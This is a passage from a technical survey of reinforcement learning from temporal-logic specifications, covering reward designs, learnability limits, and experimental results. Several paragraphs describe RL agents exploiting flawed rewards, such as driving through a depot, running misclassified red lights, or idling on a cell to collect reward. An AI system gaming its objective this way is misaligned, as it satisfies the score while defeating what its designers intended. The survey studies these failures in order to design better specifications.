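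*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves a similar result for a wider family of rewards. The highest-scoring policy is also the most compliant one for some upper limit on the rewards and some discount factor, but the theorem doesn't give these values for an unknown environment. One advantage of a fixed discount is that an agent can get close to the best score with a finite number of samples. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove this for Bozkurt and colleagues' objective in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. The same guarantee is impossible in general for LTL over infinite runs.

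### Average rewards with a memory

A learner can also maximise the long-run average reward per step, which is unaffected by any finite delay. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that, for every ω-regular formula (a class that includes all of LTL), rewards can be chosen so that the policy with the highest average is also the most likely to satisfy the formula, but only if the reward can depend on earlier steps as well as the current one.

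The proof that memory is necessary uses a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A compliant car visits once and then drives elsewhere forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for driving elsewhere. A car that never visits the station has the same average. Any reward that makes the first car optimal therefore also makes the second optimal, even though the second always breaks the rule.

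With memory, the construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A program finds groups of product states in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula, and assigns one action to each state in a group. The agent earns 1 point per step while it is in such a group and takes the assigned actions. If it deviates, it never earns reward again.

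The assigned actions matter. Suppose the agent must visit a cell repeatedly, and it can either alternate between that cell and its neighbour or stay in the neighbour. Both cells belong to the group, so a reward just for being in the group would give the maximum score to an agent that stayed in the neighbour forever.

If the designer doesn't know the possible transitions, the reward machine also records every transition the agent has experienced and recalculates the groups when a new one appears. With this reward machine, a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability, and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy whose average reward is within 0.05 of the best is therefore also within 0.05 of the best satisfaction probability, and this guarantee requires no parameter that depends on the environment.

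The disadvantage is that the machine can be very large. With only 20 possible transitions, it might have to record any of more than a million sets of transitions. Finding the best average reward is also hard. The proposed algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$ and a tolerance of $1/k$ in round $k$. From some round onwards, all its policies are optimal, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that round.

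### Costs and single-step scores

Ranking policies by a separate cost can also give a different order from ranking them by their probability of satisfying the constraint. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends above the speed limit. A car that speeds for 36 seconds on one trip in ten has an average cost of 3.6 per trip and complies on 90 per cent of trips. Another car speeds for one second on every trip, so its average cost is only 1, but it never complies. If the average cost may not exceed 2, only the second car is acceptable.

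For a safety rule with a fixed time limit, the designer can make the expected total penalty equal the probability of breaking the rule by giving a penalty of 1 for the first violation and 0 for later ones, without discounting. An automaton can track whether a violation has already occurred, because it stays in its violating state once the agent has broken the rule.

The score that Qian and Mitsch derive from a verified model has the same problem as the count of seconds. Their lemma links the sign of the score to whether a single action complies, but the sum of a driving reward and many graded scores isn't the probability that a whole trip complies.

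### A high average margin can hide violations

Suppose a bold policy meets the formula with a margin of 10 in 80 per cent of runs and breaks it with a margin of −1 in the rest, while a cautious policy always has a margin of 1. The bold policy's mean is 7.8, so a learner that maximises the mean margin picks it, although it fails in one run out of five. Changing the discount or rescaling the whole margin would not change this ranking. Capping the margin at 1 would lower the bold policy's mean to 0.6, below the cautious policy's 1, but the learner would then gain nothing from a larger margin.

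In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) prove what a high margin guarantees. A temporal behaviour tree has STL formulas as its leaves and combines them with operators such as "first this, then that", "at least three of these five" and "repeat". Minimum and maximum rules combine the leaves' margins into a margin for the whole tree.

At each step, the reward is mainly the change in the margin of the trace so far, a form of potential-based shaping. A second term penalises every moment at which the agent violates a safety leaf, because an "always" formula that the agent has already broken can't recover and would otherwise give little further feedback. A third gives credit for progress on any branch of a parallel task, which reduces masking. Over a complete run of $N$ steps, almost everything cancels. Apart from a constant that depends only on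 the starting state, the return is

$$U = \alpha\,\gamma_s^N \rho + S,$$

where $\rho$ is the final margin, $\alpha$ a scale, $\gamma_s$ the discount in the shaping term and $S \le 0$ the total safety penalty. A run that breaks the specification has $U \le 0$. If $U^*$ is the highest value any run can reach, then

$$\Pr(\text{satisfied}) \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}.$$

With $\alpha = \gamma_s = 1$, no safety penalties and a highest possible margin of 10, the bound guarantees that the bold policy satisfies the specification at least 78 per cent of the time, close to the true 80. It guarantees only 10 per cent for the cautious policy, which always complies. The bound is correct for both, but a designer who used it to choose between them would pick the less compliant one. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that in random environments the highest-scoring policy need not be the most compliant.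 But every policy with the highest return satisfies the specification with probability 1 if the environment is deterministic, there are finitely many actions and every starting state allows a run with $U > 0$.

### Experiments with temporal behaviour trees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also use the tree as a curriculum. Their program trains one policy on the leaves first and then on larger and larger parts of the tree. It moves on when the policy's average margin or success rate over the last 80 episodes passes a threshold. If progress stalls, it returns to the leaf with the lowest margins.

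They tested the method in a grid world and on a point that moves continuously in a plane. The grid tasks were to reach a target, to visit red and then blue, to do that three times in a row, and to reach a target among 14 obstacles. The point had to reach a target, in one task while keeping away from hazards. Every method used the same learning algorithm, PPO, for 2 million steps with 20 random seeds, followed by 100 test episodes per seed. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that satisfied the specification:

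| Method | Grid: reach | Grid: red, then blue | Grid: three times | Grid: reach and avoid | Point: reach | Point: reach and avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree with curriculum | 100 | 100 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 64 |
| Margin reward (STL shaping) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 100 | 0 |
| Curriculum from an automaton (AGCL) | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate policy per subtask (SPECTRL) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
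| One point on completion | 100 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| LDBA reward of Hahn and colleagues | 100 | 95 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 14 |

The LDBA reward has the better guarantee in random environments, but the margin rewards did better on most tasks. A reward can score the most compliant policy highest and still leave that policy hard to find. None of the tasks requires choosing between a policy that reliably complies by a small margin and one that complies less reliably but by a large margin, so these results don't show how often maximizing the mean margin leads to the wrong policy in practice.

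Krsmanović and Finkbeiner credit the curriculum for the gains on the two avoidance tasks, but their tests of the components suggest that the safety penalty mattered at least as much for the moving point. Success on that task fell from 64 per cent to 0 without the penalty, and to 37 per cent without the curriculum. The run without the curriculum still used the full reward, so the added reward terms account for much of the improvement over plain margin shaping. Switching off the return to weak leaves lowered success only slightly, to 60 per cent. On the grid, removing the curriculum lowered success from 85 to 74 per cent. Removing the safety penalty there changed nothing, because a collision ended the episode before the penalty could apply.

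Success also depends on the weights. Lowering the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the point's success rate to 20 per cent, while raising it to 1 increased the rate to 72 per cent. Changing the reward scale from 5 to 10 raised the success rate on the grid from 85 to 98 per cent but lowered it for the point from 64 to 47 per cent.

The terms in the theorem cancel only if the shaping discount equals the learner's own discount, but in the main experiments the first was 1 and the second 0.995. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set both to 0.995, so that PPO would maximise exactly the return in the theorem, success fell from 64 per cent to 0 on the point's avoidance task and from 85 to 76 per cent on the grid. One possible reason is that with a shaping discount below 1, an agent whose margin is negative receives a small reward at each step for standing still. These rewards cancel by the end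 of a run, but they could still mislead a learner early in training.

### What remains true for neural networks

Some of these results hold for any policy. Under eventual discounting, $(1-\gamma)$ times a policy's expected return is at least its satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most $\log(1/\gamma)\,O_\pi$. The behaviour-tree bound also holds for any policy, on tasks of limited length. Both bounds apply to the policy's true expected return, which a designer can estimate by running the policy. Neither corrects for errors in the return predicted by a critic network, which may be too high or too low.

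Hasanbeig and colleagues' convergence proof and the average-reward construction both assume finitely many states and actions, so the guarantee that learning finds the best policy doesn't extend to infinite state or action spaces. In the behaviour-tree experiments, policies trained with the same reward differed widely between random seeds.

The thresholds are also less certain to exist when states are continuous. Hahn and colleagues' proof that a suitable $\zeta$ exists relies on comparing finitely many policies, which guarantees a gap between the best and the next best. With continuous states there can be infinitely many policies, some arbitrarily close to the best, and then there may be no $\zeta$ that ranks them all correctly. A value of $\zeta$ near 1 can still keep the loss small if failing runs make few accepting transitions. *DeepLTL* extends the bound for eventual discounting from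 a single formula to a probability distribution over formulas.

For tasks that end, a designer can train on a margin and then choose among the trained policies by their success rates in new test runs. This could have made a large difference for the moving point. Of the 20 policies that averaged 64 per cent, 8 satisfied the specification in at least 90 per cent of test episodes and 2 never satisfied it.

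## Can compliance be learned from a limited number of trials?

A reward that ranks the most compliant policy first is useful only if the agent can find that policy in a practical number of trials. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most LTL formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee this in every environment. A guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Stay within the speed limit for the next 120 steps" meets this condition, but "never speed" and "eventually reach the depot" don't.

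The guarantee in question is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a risk of failure $\delta$. After $N$ steps of experience, the program must output a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\Pr\big(V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^{*} - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the policy's satisfaction probability and $V^{*}$ the highest achievable one. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine training runs in ten must produce a policy within five percentage points of the best. The number $N$ may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the designer doesn't know them.

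### Two environments that differ in one unlikely event

Suppose a robot stands outside a depot that has two buttons. In one environment, each press of button 1 opens the depot with a small probability $p$, each press of button 2 permanently locks the robot out with probability $p$, and all other presses do nothing. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. The formula is $\Diamond\,\text{depot}$. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button gets in with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never gets in.

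If every press during training did nothing, the robot's data are the same in both environments, and the program can only guess. The chance of $N$ presses without any effect is $(1-p)^N$, so in at least one of the environments the program fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 presses if $p$ is one in a hundred and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed $N$ is enough for every environment. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the proof covers even a program that can try any action in any state at any time.

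The argument extends to every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each such formula, some pattern of behaviour can repeat any number of times, and what happens next can still change whether the formula is satisfied. A car that circles the block forever without speeding satisfies $\Box\neg\text{speeding}$, but after any number of laps it could still speed. A car that circles forever without reaching the depot violates $\Diamond\,\text{depot}$, but after any number of laps it could still arrive. Yang and colleagues build these patterns into the two environments so that, as before, satisfying the formula depends on choosing the correct button.

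They also ran several existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned the correct action, but the number of samples they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell. A designer who doesn't know $p$ can't tell how far along the learning curve a training run is.

### What a guarantee "in the limit" is worth

The theorem is consistent with the convergence proofs for Q-learning. A robot that presses both buttons forever will eventually see one of them work, so in the limit it learns the correct policy. But the designer can't name a number of steps after which the robot has probably learned it.

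Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use such a guarantee to build a program that, with probability 1, outputs only optimal policies after some stage. The program learns to reach a target, a problem to which LTL objectives can be reduced. In stage $k$ it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, and it sets both the tolerance and the risk of failure to $1/2^k$. At some stage the assumption becomes true, and the PAC guarantee holds from then on. Later the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The risks of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

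That stage depends on the environment. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, but it is tiny. For an environment with four states, two actions and transition probabilities that are all multiples of one half, the bound is $2^{-40}$, so the proof guarantees optimal policies only from stage 40.

In practice the program was much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. But on the one benchmark described in detail, a model of processes competing for shared resources, the program's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16. A user in an unknown environment would have to rely on those bounds, and so would have had an optimal policy long before having evidence that it was optimal. The bounds can also be wrong at an early stage, because the program may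 mistake a loop with a very unlikely exit for a loop with none.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to require the robot to reach the depot within, say, 1,000 steps. If $p$ is one in a million, even the correct button opens the depot in only 0.1 per cent of runs, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the robot's chance of success. If $p$ is large enough for the choice to matter within 1,000 steps, the robot will probably see a button work during a training period of reasonable length.

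Yang and colleagues prove that compliance can be learned from a limited number of trials for every formula with a fixed horizon. They convert the formula into a sum of rewards over that many steps and apply a known bound. The designer regains the full PAC guarantee while assuming only that the environment has finitely many states and actions. The result also covers STL formulas with time limits, once time is divided into steps. But imposing a fixed horizon changes what a formula means, since a car that arrives one step late has failed, and a patrol robot can break down right after the deadline and still comply.

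### Scoring mostly the early steps

A designer can also keep the unlimited horizon and replace the verdict with a score on which late events have little effect. Such a score is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every $\epsilon$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$ of each other. Ordinary discounted reward has this property because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing.

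Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that every uniformly continuous score is PAC-learnable. This holds because a program can cut off each run at $H$ and treat the task as one with a deadline. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute $H$ too. The result covers both Bozkurt and colleagues' acceptance reward and reward machines with a fixed discount.

The guarantee concerns the score, though, and the right discount still depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues add that their proof strategy also works for the rewards of Hahn and colleagues and of Hasanbeig and colleagues, but this can be true only if the learner discounts every step. If it discounts only when the agent earns a reward, a run that has earned nothing after $H$ steps can still end with the full score or with zero, and the two-button argument applies again.

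### Assuming something about the environment

If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the robot in the two-button problem needs only about 4,600 presses of one button to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing its effect. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the right button can be identified immediately, because only one button can open the depot. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that Fu and Topcu's 2014 guarantee relies on knowledge of this kind.

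Perez and colleagues assume instead that the designer knows the environment's recurrence time $T$. Under any fixed policy, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state in such a group twice. The steps up to that point are enough to tell what the run will do forever.

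Their program, ω-PAC, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has tried an action $k$ times, it treats the action as a sure success, so the policy it computes is drawn to whatever it hasn't yet explored. After $k$ tries, it uses the observed frequencies. It stops when the current policy can reach only well-explored states within $T$ steps. For $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the required number of tries is

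$$k = \left\lceil \frac{-\ln(\delta'/2)}{2\varepsilon'^2} \right\rceil, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{|S|\,T}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{|S|\,|A|}.$$

This is polynomial in every quantity, but the numbers are large. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The problem had 12 states, including the automaton, and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 71 million tries for each of the 48 combinations of state and action. The theorem then guarantees a policy within $6\varepsilon$, or 30 percentage points, of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal, so they suspect that far fewer tries would be enough.

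A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper bound on $T$:

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\big(1 - p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

On the same grid, the smallest probability is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. Knowing $p_{\min}$ therefore restores the guarantee in principle, but it can require an absurd number of samples even on a tiny grid. The assumption is also hard to justify for a physical machine, because it rules out any fault rarer than the stated minimum, and safety requirements often concern rare faults.

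### Checking a finished policy

It might seem easier to check one given policy than to find the best. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, show that the same obstacle remains. They look for a certificate that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. The certificate assigns each state $s$ a number $V(s) \ge 0$ that is expected to fall by at least some fixed amount $c > 0$ at every step outside the target:

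$$V(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + c.$$

A certificate that can't go below zero can't keep falling forever, so the policy must reach the target. One such certificate is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 per step.

If the only way forward is a transition that the agent has never seen, its data fit an environment in which that transition doesn't exist. No number of samples fixed in advance is then enough to tell a valid certificate from an invalid one. A known $p_{\min}$ again helps. The program estimates the transition probabilities, calculates the expected number of steps, and uses the result as a certificate for the true environment. The sample bound is polynomial in

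$$\frac{D}{(p_{\min}/2)^{D}},$$

where $D$ is the largest number of steps that separates any state from the target along its shortest path. For $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and $D = 10$, this is about $10^{14}$. Nobody knows yet whether the exponential growth is unavoidable.

Akshay and colleagues calculated certificates for seven small models, then slightly altered the transition probabilities to test how well the certificates carried over. All seven remained valid, although the theory guaranteed validity for only four. They established this using the true probabilities, which someone facing an unknown environment wouldn't have.

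A deadline makes checking compliance much simpler. If a finished policy complies in all 300 of 300 independent full-length test runs, its violation rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the transition probabilities are.

### Why acceptance rewards are sparse

Even where a guarantee is possible, an agent may take a very long time to get its first reward. Suppose a task gives a reward only after the agent reaches four subgoals in a fixed order, and random exploration has a one in ten chance of reaching each subgoal in turn. The agent will complete the sequence about once in 10,000 episodes. This problem differs from the one in the theorem because the agent could reach the subgoals easily if it knew what to do.

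Partial credit for progress through the automaton helps, as in the Cycle Experience Replay of Shah and colleagues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead uses the formula to generate counterfactual experiences from each step. This works because the environment responds in the same way whatever the automaton state. If a robot reaches area B before it has visited A, the program can also record the same move as if the robot had already visited A, and so start learning the later part of the task early. The method did better than its competitors on several tasks, but its optimality guarantee only covers discrete states and actions.

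Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, argue that automaton states are themselves too coarse a record of progress. Their program splits the formula into parts and marks each one as true, false or open at each time step. The formula $\Diamond\,\text{key A} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{key B}$ has five parts: the whole formula, the two "eventually" clauses and the two labels. At the start, both labels are false and the other three parts are open. When the agent picks up key A, $\Diamond\,\text{key A}$ becomes true, while the clause for key B and the whole formula stay open.

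The difference is larger for a rule such as "whenever $a$ happens, $b$ must happen at the next step". An automaton for this rule has four states, while the tracker's five parts allow up to 243 combinations of marks at each time step. Brindise and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when its record differs from those of earlier runs, so that it looks for new ways to do the task.

The researchers haven't trained an agent this way yet, and the proposal has an obvious weakness. The record includes the time of every event, so an agent could earn the novelty reward by picking up the same key one step later. They also describe a condensed record that drops exact timing, and a reward based on that version would avoid the problem. The richer record also requires more computation because the policy has to take it as an input, and that computation grows with the square of the length of the run.

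### Agents that follow formulas they have not seen

An agent trained on one formula has to be retrained if the formula changes. Several groups therefore train a single policy that takes the formula as an input, so that the same training serves many tasks. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SemLTL. In each training episode, the agent gets a random formula and earns 1 point per visit to an accepting state. To deal with sparse rewards, training starts with single-goal formulas and moves on to harder ones once the agent does well.

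The policy needs a numerical description of the formula, and similar tasks should have similar descriptions. SemLTL uses a modern translation in which each automaton state carries the formula the agent still has to satisfy. It estimates how close that formula is to being satisfied by treating each temporal part as an independent true-or-false variable and calculating the share of combinations that make the formula true. For $\Diamond\,\text{red} \wedge \Diamond\Box\,\text{yellow}$, the share is one in four. Once the robot has visited red, only $\Diamond\Box\,\text{yellow}$ remains, and the share rises to one in two. The policy receives the change in this share that each label would cause, which is +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow before the robot visits red.

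These numbers cover only the next label, so SemLTL adds others that indicate which labels will matter afterwards. In a small test, the agent must fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. It enters one of two rooms on a one-way conveyor belt, so it can't go back. An agent that considers only the parcel can't tell which room to enter and succeeds at most half the time. SemLTL learned to choose the correct room, but without the additional numbers its success rate stayed at 50 per cent.

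Abate and colleagues then tested new formulas in a grid of letters and on a simulated robot among coloured zones. The table gives success rates in per cent for tasks that end:

| Task family | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: small tasks | 9 | 67 | 98 | 98 |
| Letters: avoid different letters at each stage | 233 | 57 | timed out | 99 |
| Letters: avoid one letter throughout | 1,072 | 12 | timed out | 91 |
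| Letters: react to triggers | 300 | 74 | timed out | 100 |
| Zones: small tasks | 9 | 52 | 93 | 92 |
| Zones: avoid different zones at each stage | 83 | 66 | 98 | 93 |
| Zones: avoid one zone throughout | 1,162 | 39 | timed out | 79 |

DeepLTL searches all the accepting paths of the automaton before it acts, and it timed out if it hadn't chosen an action after ten minutes. Where it finished, it did about as well as SemLTL or slightly better. SemLTL has the advantage of building automaton states only as the agent reaches them, an average of about seven of the 1,162 in the last row. About one in five SemLTL runs failed in that row, its weakest result.

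### SpecRLBench

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, compare five methods for unseen formulas in letter grids, among coloured zones and on a simulated robot arm, with 19 variants in all. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on formulas like those in training and then on formulas of a kind the agent had not met:

| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 1 | 58 / 4 | 37 / 0 |
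| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 66 | 85 / 63 | 90 / 82 |
| RAD-Embeddings | 91 / 79 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 70 | 84 / 71 | 98 / 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 94 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

LTL2Action gives the policy the structure of the whole remaining formula and almost never succeeds on new kinds of formula. GenZ-LTL, which Guo and colleagues developed themselves, gives the policy only the current subgoal, which can resemble ones from training even when the full formula is new. Longer sequences of subgoals lowered the success rates of several methods. Longer lists of regions to avoid did too, even for GenZ-LTL.

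Tasks without an end led to many more violations. When the robot had to keep visiting two zones forever and stay out of two others, it entered a forbidden zone in 46 per cent of runs with GCRL-LTL, 34 per cent with DeepLTL and 4 per cent with GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL treats safety as a separate hard constraint, while the other two avoid danger using a threshold that is hard to set for every formula. The 4 per cent figure covers only the length of a test run, so the rate over an unlimited run could be higher.

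Guo and colleagues also tested the single-robot policies in teams, with a central program assigning the subgoals. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs when each robot had its own task and in 69 per cent when the robots had to be in the same zone at the same time. These tests ignored collisions between robots. None of the methods could handle tasks in which one robot must wait for another, because the robots couldn't communicate.

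GenZ-LTL's lead may also be partly due to the choice of tasks. Agents that see only their current subgoal tend to fail on the conveyor belt, but a robot among coloured zones can usually turn back after a short-sighted choice. The benchmark doesn't include SemLTL, and Abate and colleagues didn't test GenZ-LTL, so it isn't known which would do better on a task that combines unfamiliar formulas with choices the agent can't undo.

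## Are the formula and the labels right?

An agent that succeeds in every test run has satisfied the formula as written, according to the labels a program assigned to each state. If the formula omits part of what the designer wanted, or a label is wrong, the agent can score just as well while doing the wrong thing.

### A car that never stops at the depot

The delivery car's formula was $\Box\neg\text{speeding} \wedge \Diamond\text{depot}$, which doesn't require the car to stop. A car that enters the depot at 50 km/h and leaves by the other gate satisfies it, because "depot" only has to be true for a moment. An automaton reward gives this car the same score as one that parks at the loading bay, so any time penalty decides between them. Braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds over 32 metres, which the car could cover in 2.3 seconds without braking. With a penalty of 0.1 points per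 second, the extra 2.3 seconds lower the score by 0.23 points, and the learner will settle on driving through.

The designer can change the second part to $\Diamond(\text{depot} \wedge \text{stopped})$, but then the car may stop for one step and drive off. The formula $\Diamond\Box(\text{depot} \wedge \text{stopped})$ requires it to eventually stop there and stay, but still leaves out the parcel.

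Hand-written rewards have gaps of this kind too, and exploiting one is called reward hacking. They also have gaps that come from their weights. Knox and colleagues had to add up the terms over whole trips to find driving rewards that scored a crash halfway above staying parked. A formula that is the whole objective has no weights, so its only gaps are missing or misstated requirements, and a designer can look for them by checking what behaviour the formula allows. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, makes this case for a warehouse robot that must "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". He argues that a reward derived from such a specification keeps a clear meaning that a program can check.

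The objection is that people are bad at reading formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested whether people could tell if a system constrained by temporal-logic specifications was safe and would reach its goal. The results suggest that such specifications are not inherently interpretable, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how interpretable these formulas are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) looked for misconceptions about LTL rather than slips in particular formulas.

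The weighbridge rule shows how easily this happens. "Pass the weighbridge before entering the depot" became $\neg\text{depot}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{weighed}$, but "until" also requires that the car is weighed at some point. A car that stays away from both places therefore violates the formula but obeys the English rule. Adding "$\vee\ \Box\neg\text{depot}$" fixes this. So formulas do make gaps easier to find, but mainly for someone who tests them on example runs, since reading them over is a weak check.

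### When a camera supplies the labels

Even a correct formula can give the agent wrong feedback if the labels are wrong. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that most work on temporal tasks assumes that the agent observes the labels perfectly. This holds in a grid world, because the simulator records which cell is the depot. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a car on a road must instead use cameras and laser scanners to work out whether a pedestrian is crossing or what colour a light is.

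The checking program relies on the classifier's labels, so if the classifier labels a dangerous state "safe", the agent gets the same reward as in a state that really is safe. Random errors mostly weaken the signal. If the classifier misses one red light in ten, the agent still gets a penalty for running the other nine. Systematic errors are worse because the agent can learn to exploit them. If the classifier reads every light as green in low sun, driving through a red light in low sun saves time and brings no penalty, so the car will learn to do it.

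Accurate sensors can also mislead when what they detect is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. One visit to every cell would produce 1.98 true detections and 1.06 false ones on average, so the probability that a detection is correct is only 0.65.

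### What agents do when they are unsure of the labels

Li, Chen and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to track its progress through a reward machine with an unreliable classifier. It can take each label at face value. It can keep a probability for each state of the machine and update it as if the errors were independent. Or it can use a neural network that estimates the machine's state from the whole history. They saw the following behaviour:

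| Task | Labels at face value | Independent updates | Estimate from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to the depot | Digs up fool's gold and leaves | Digs in the same spots repeatedly | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the red light | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean the kitchen, then leave | Cleans it | Wanders about outside | Cleans it |

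In the traffic task, the robot's camera only faces forwards, so the robot can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, and an agent that rounds that probability down to "not red" concludes that it has broken no rule.

Independent updates fail because the agent counts the same evidence repeatedly. If a spot has a 30 per cent chance of holding gold, the agent's belief that the spot holds gold is $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, or 83 per cent after five, although the later digs reveal nothing new. Similarly, each kitchen chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but after ten steps outside the door, the agent's belief that any given chore is done reaches 98 per cent.

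All these agents trained on correct rewards, and the errors affected only their beliefs about their own progress. In compliance feedback, the same labels usually also determine the reward, so the learner would have no accurate signal to correct its errors. Estimating from history did nearly as well as perfect labels in every task, but outside the simple gold-mining task the network needed 2,000 episodes with true labels.

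Umili and colleagues try to avoid needing labelled data. Their agent is given the formula but not what its symbols look like. They build the automaton into a neural network as a fixed layer and train the perception part on both the data and the formula. One of their tasks is to visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then a door, without touching lava. If a run earns the final reward, the images along the way must have included a pickaxe, a gem and a door. But the pickaxe and the gem are interchangeable in the formula, so the network can't learn from the reward alone which is which. The method also needs an environment that already gives the right reward.

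### Computing the reward from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the reward itself comes from uncertain labels. Their program, Prob-IRM, also has to learn the reward machine from past runs. It keeps a belief $\tilde u_t$ about the machine's state and pays the agent for changes in that belief:

$$r_t = \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(\text{done}) - \tilde u_t(\text{done})\big] - \big[\tilde u_{t+1}(\text{failed}) - \tilde u_t(\text{failed})\big].$$

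The updates treat errors as independent, so an agent that stands still on the coffee cell becomes more certain, going from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. If coffee were the last step of the task, the agent would earn reward for standing there. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

The experiments covered six tasks: three errands in a simulated office and three tasks in which a floating ball had to touch balls of certain colours. They compared Prob-IRM with a learner that ignores noise, a hand-written reward machine, and a network that has memory but no reward machine. When a sensor reported an object, the report was right with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8, and in the main tests only the sensors for the first objects were noisy. Even the 0.8 level is milder than it sounds, because coffee is in only 2 of 108 cells and a sensor must be right 99.5 per cent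 of the time overall for 80 per cent of its coffee reports to be right.

Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at the first two levels. At 0.8 it did worse on one task, which required visiting four places in order. The learner that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy sensors. The network without a machine failed on all three errands even with perfect sensors.

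Noise was much more harmful in longer tasks. At the 0.8 level, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and dropped sharply with five. If each of five detections is right with probability 0.8, only about a third of successful runs are recorded without errors.

When Parac and colleagues made every sensor in the coffee task noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct hand-written one. With the correct machine, each step adds a little to the estimated probability that the robot has already fetched and delivered the coffee, and over a long episode this builds up until the program ends the run too early. The probability grew more slowly with the learned machine. A specification that is right for perfect labels can therefore be the wrong one to train on when labels are noisy. In another test, with simple trained classifiers in place of the artificial sensors,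 neither machine led to fully successful behaviour.

All these results depend on the program always receiving correct information about whether a run ended in success or failure, as if a supervisor had checked. The experiments don't test what happens when nobody ever corrects a false "safe" label.

### Asking a person which runs are acceptable

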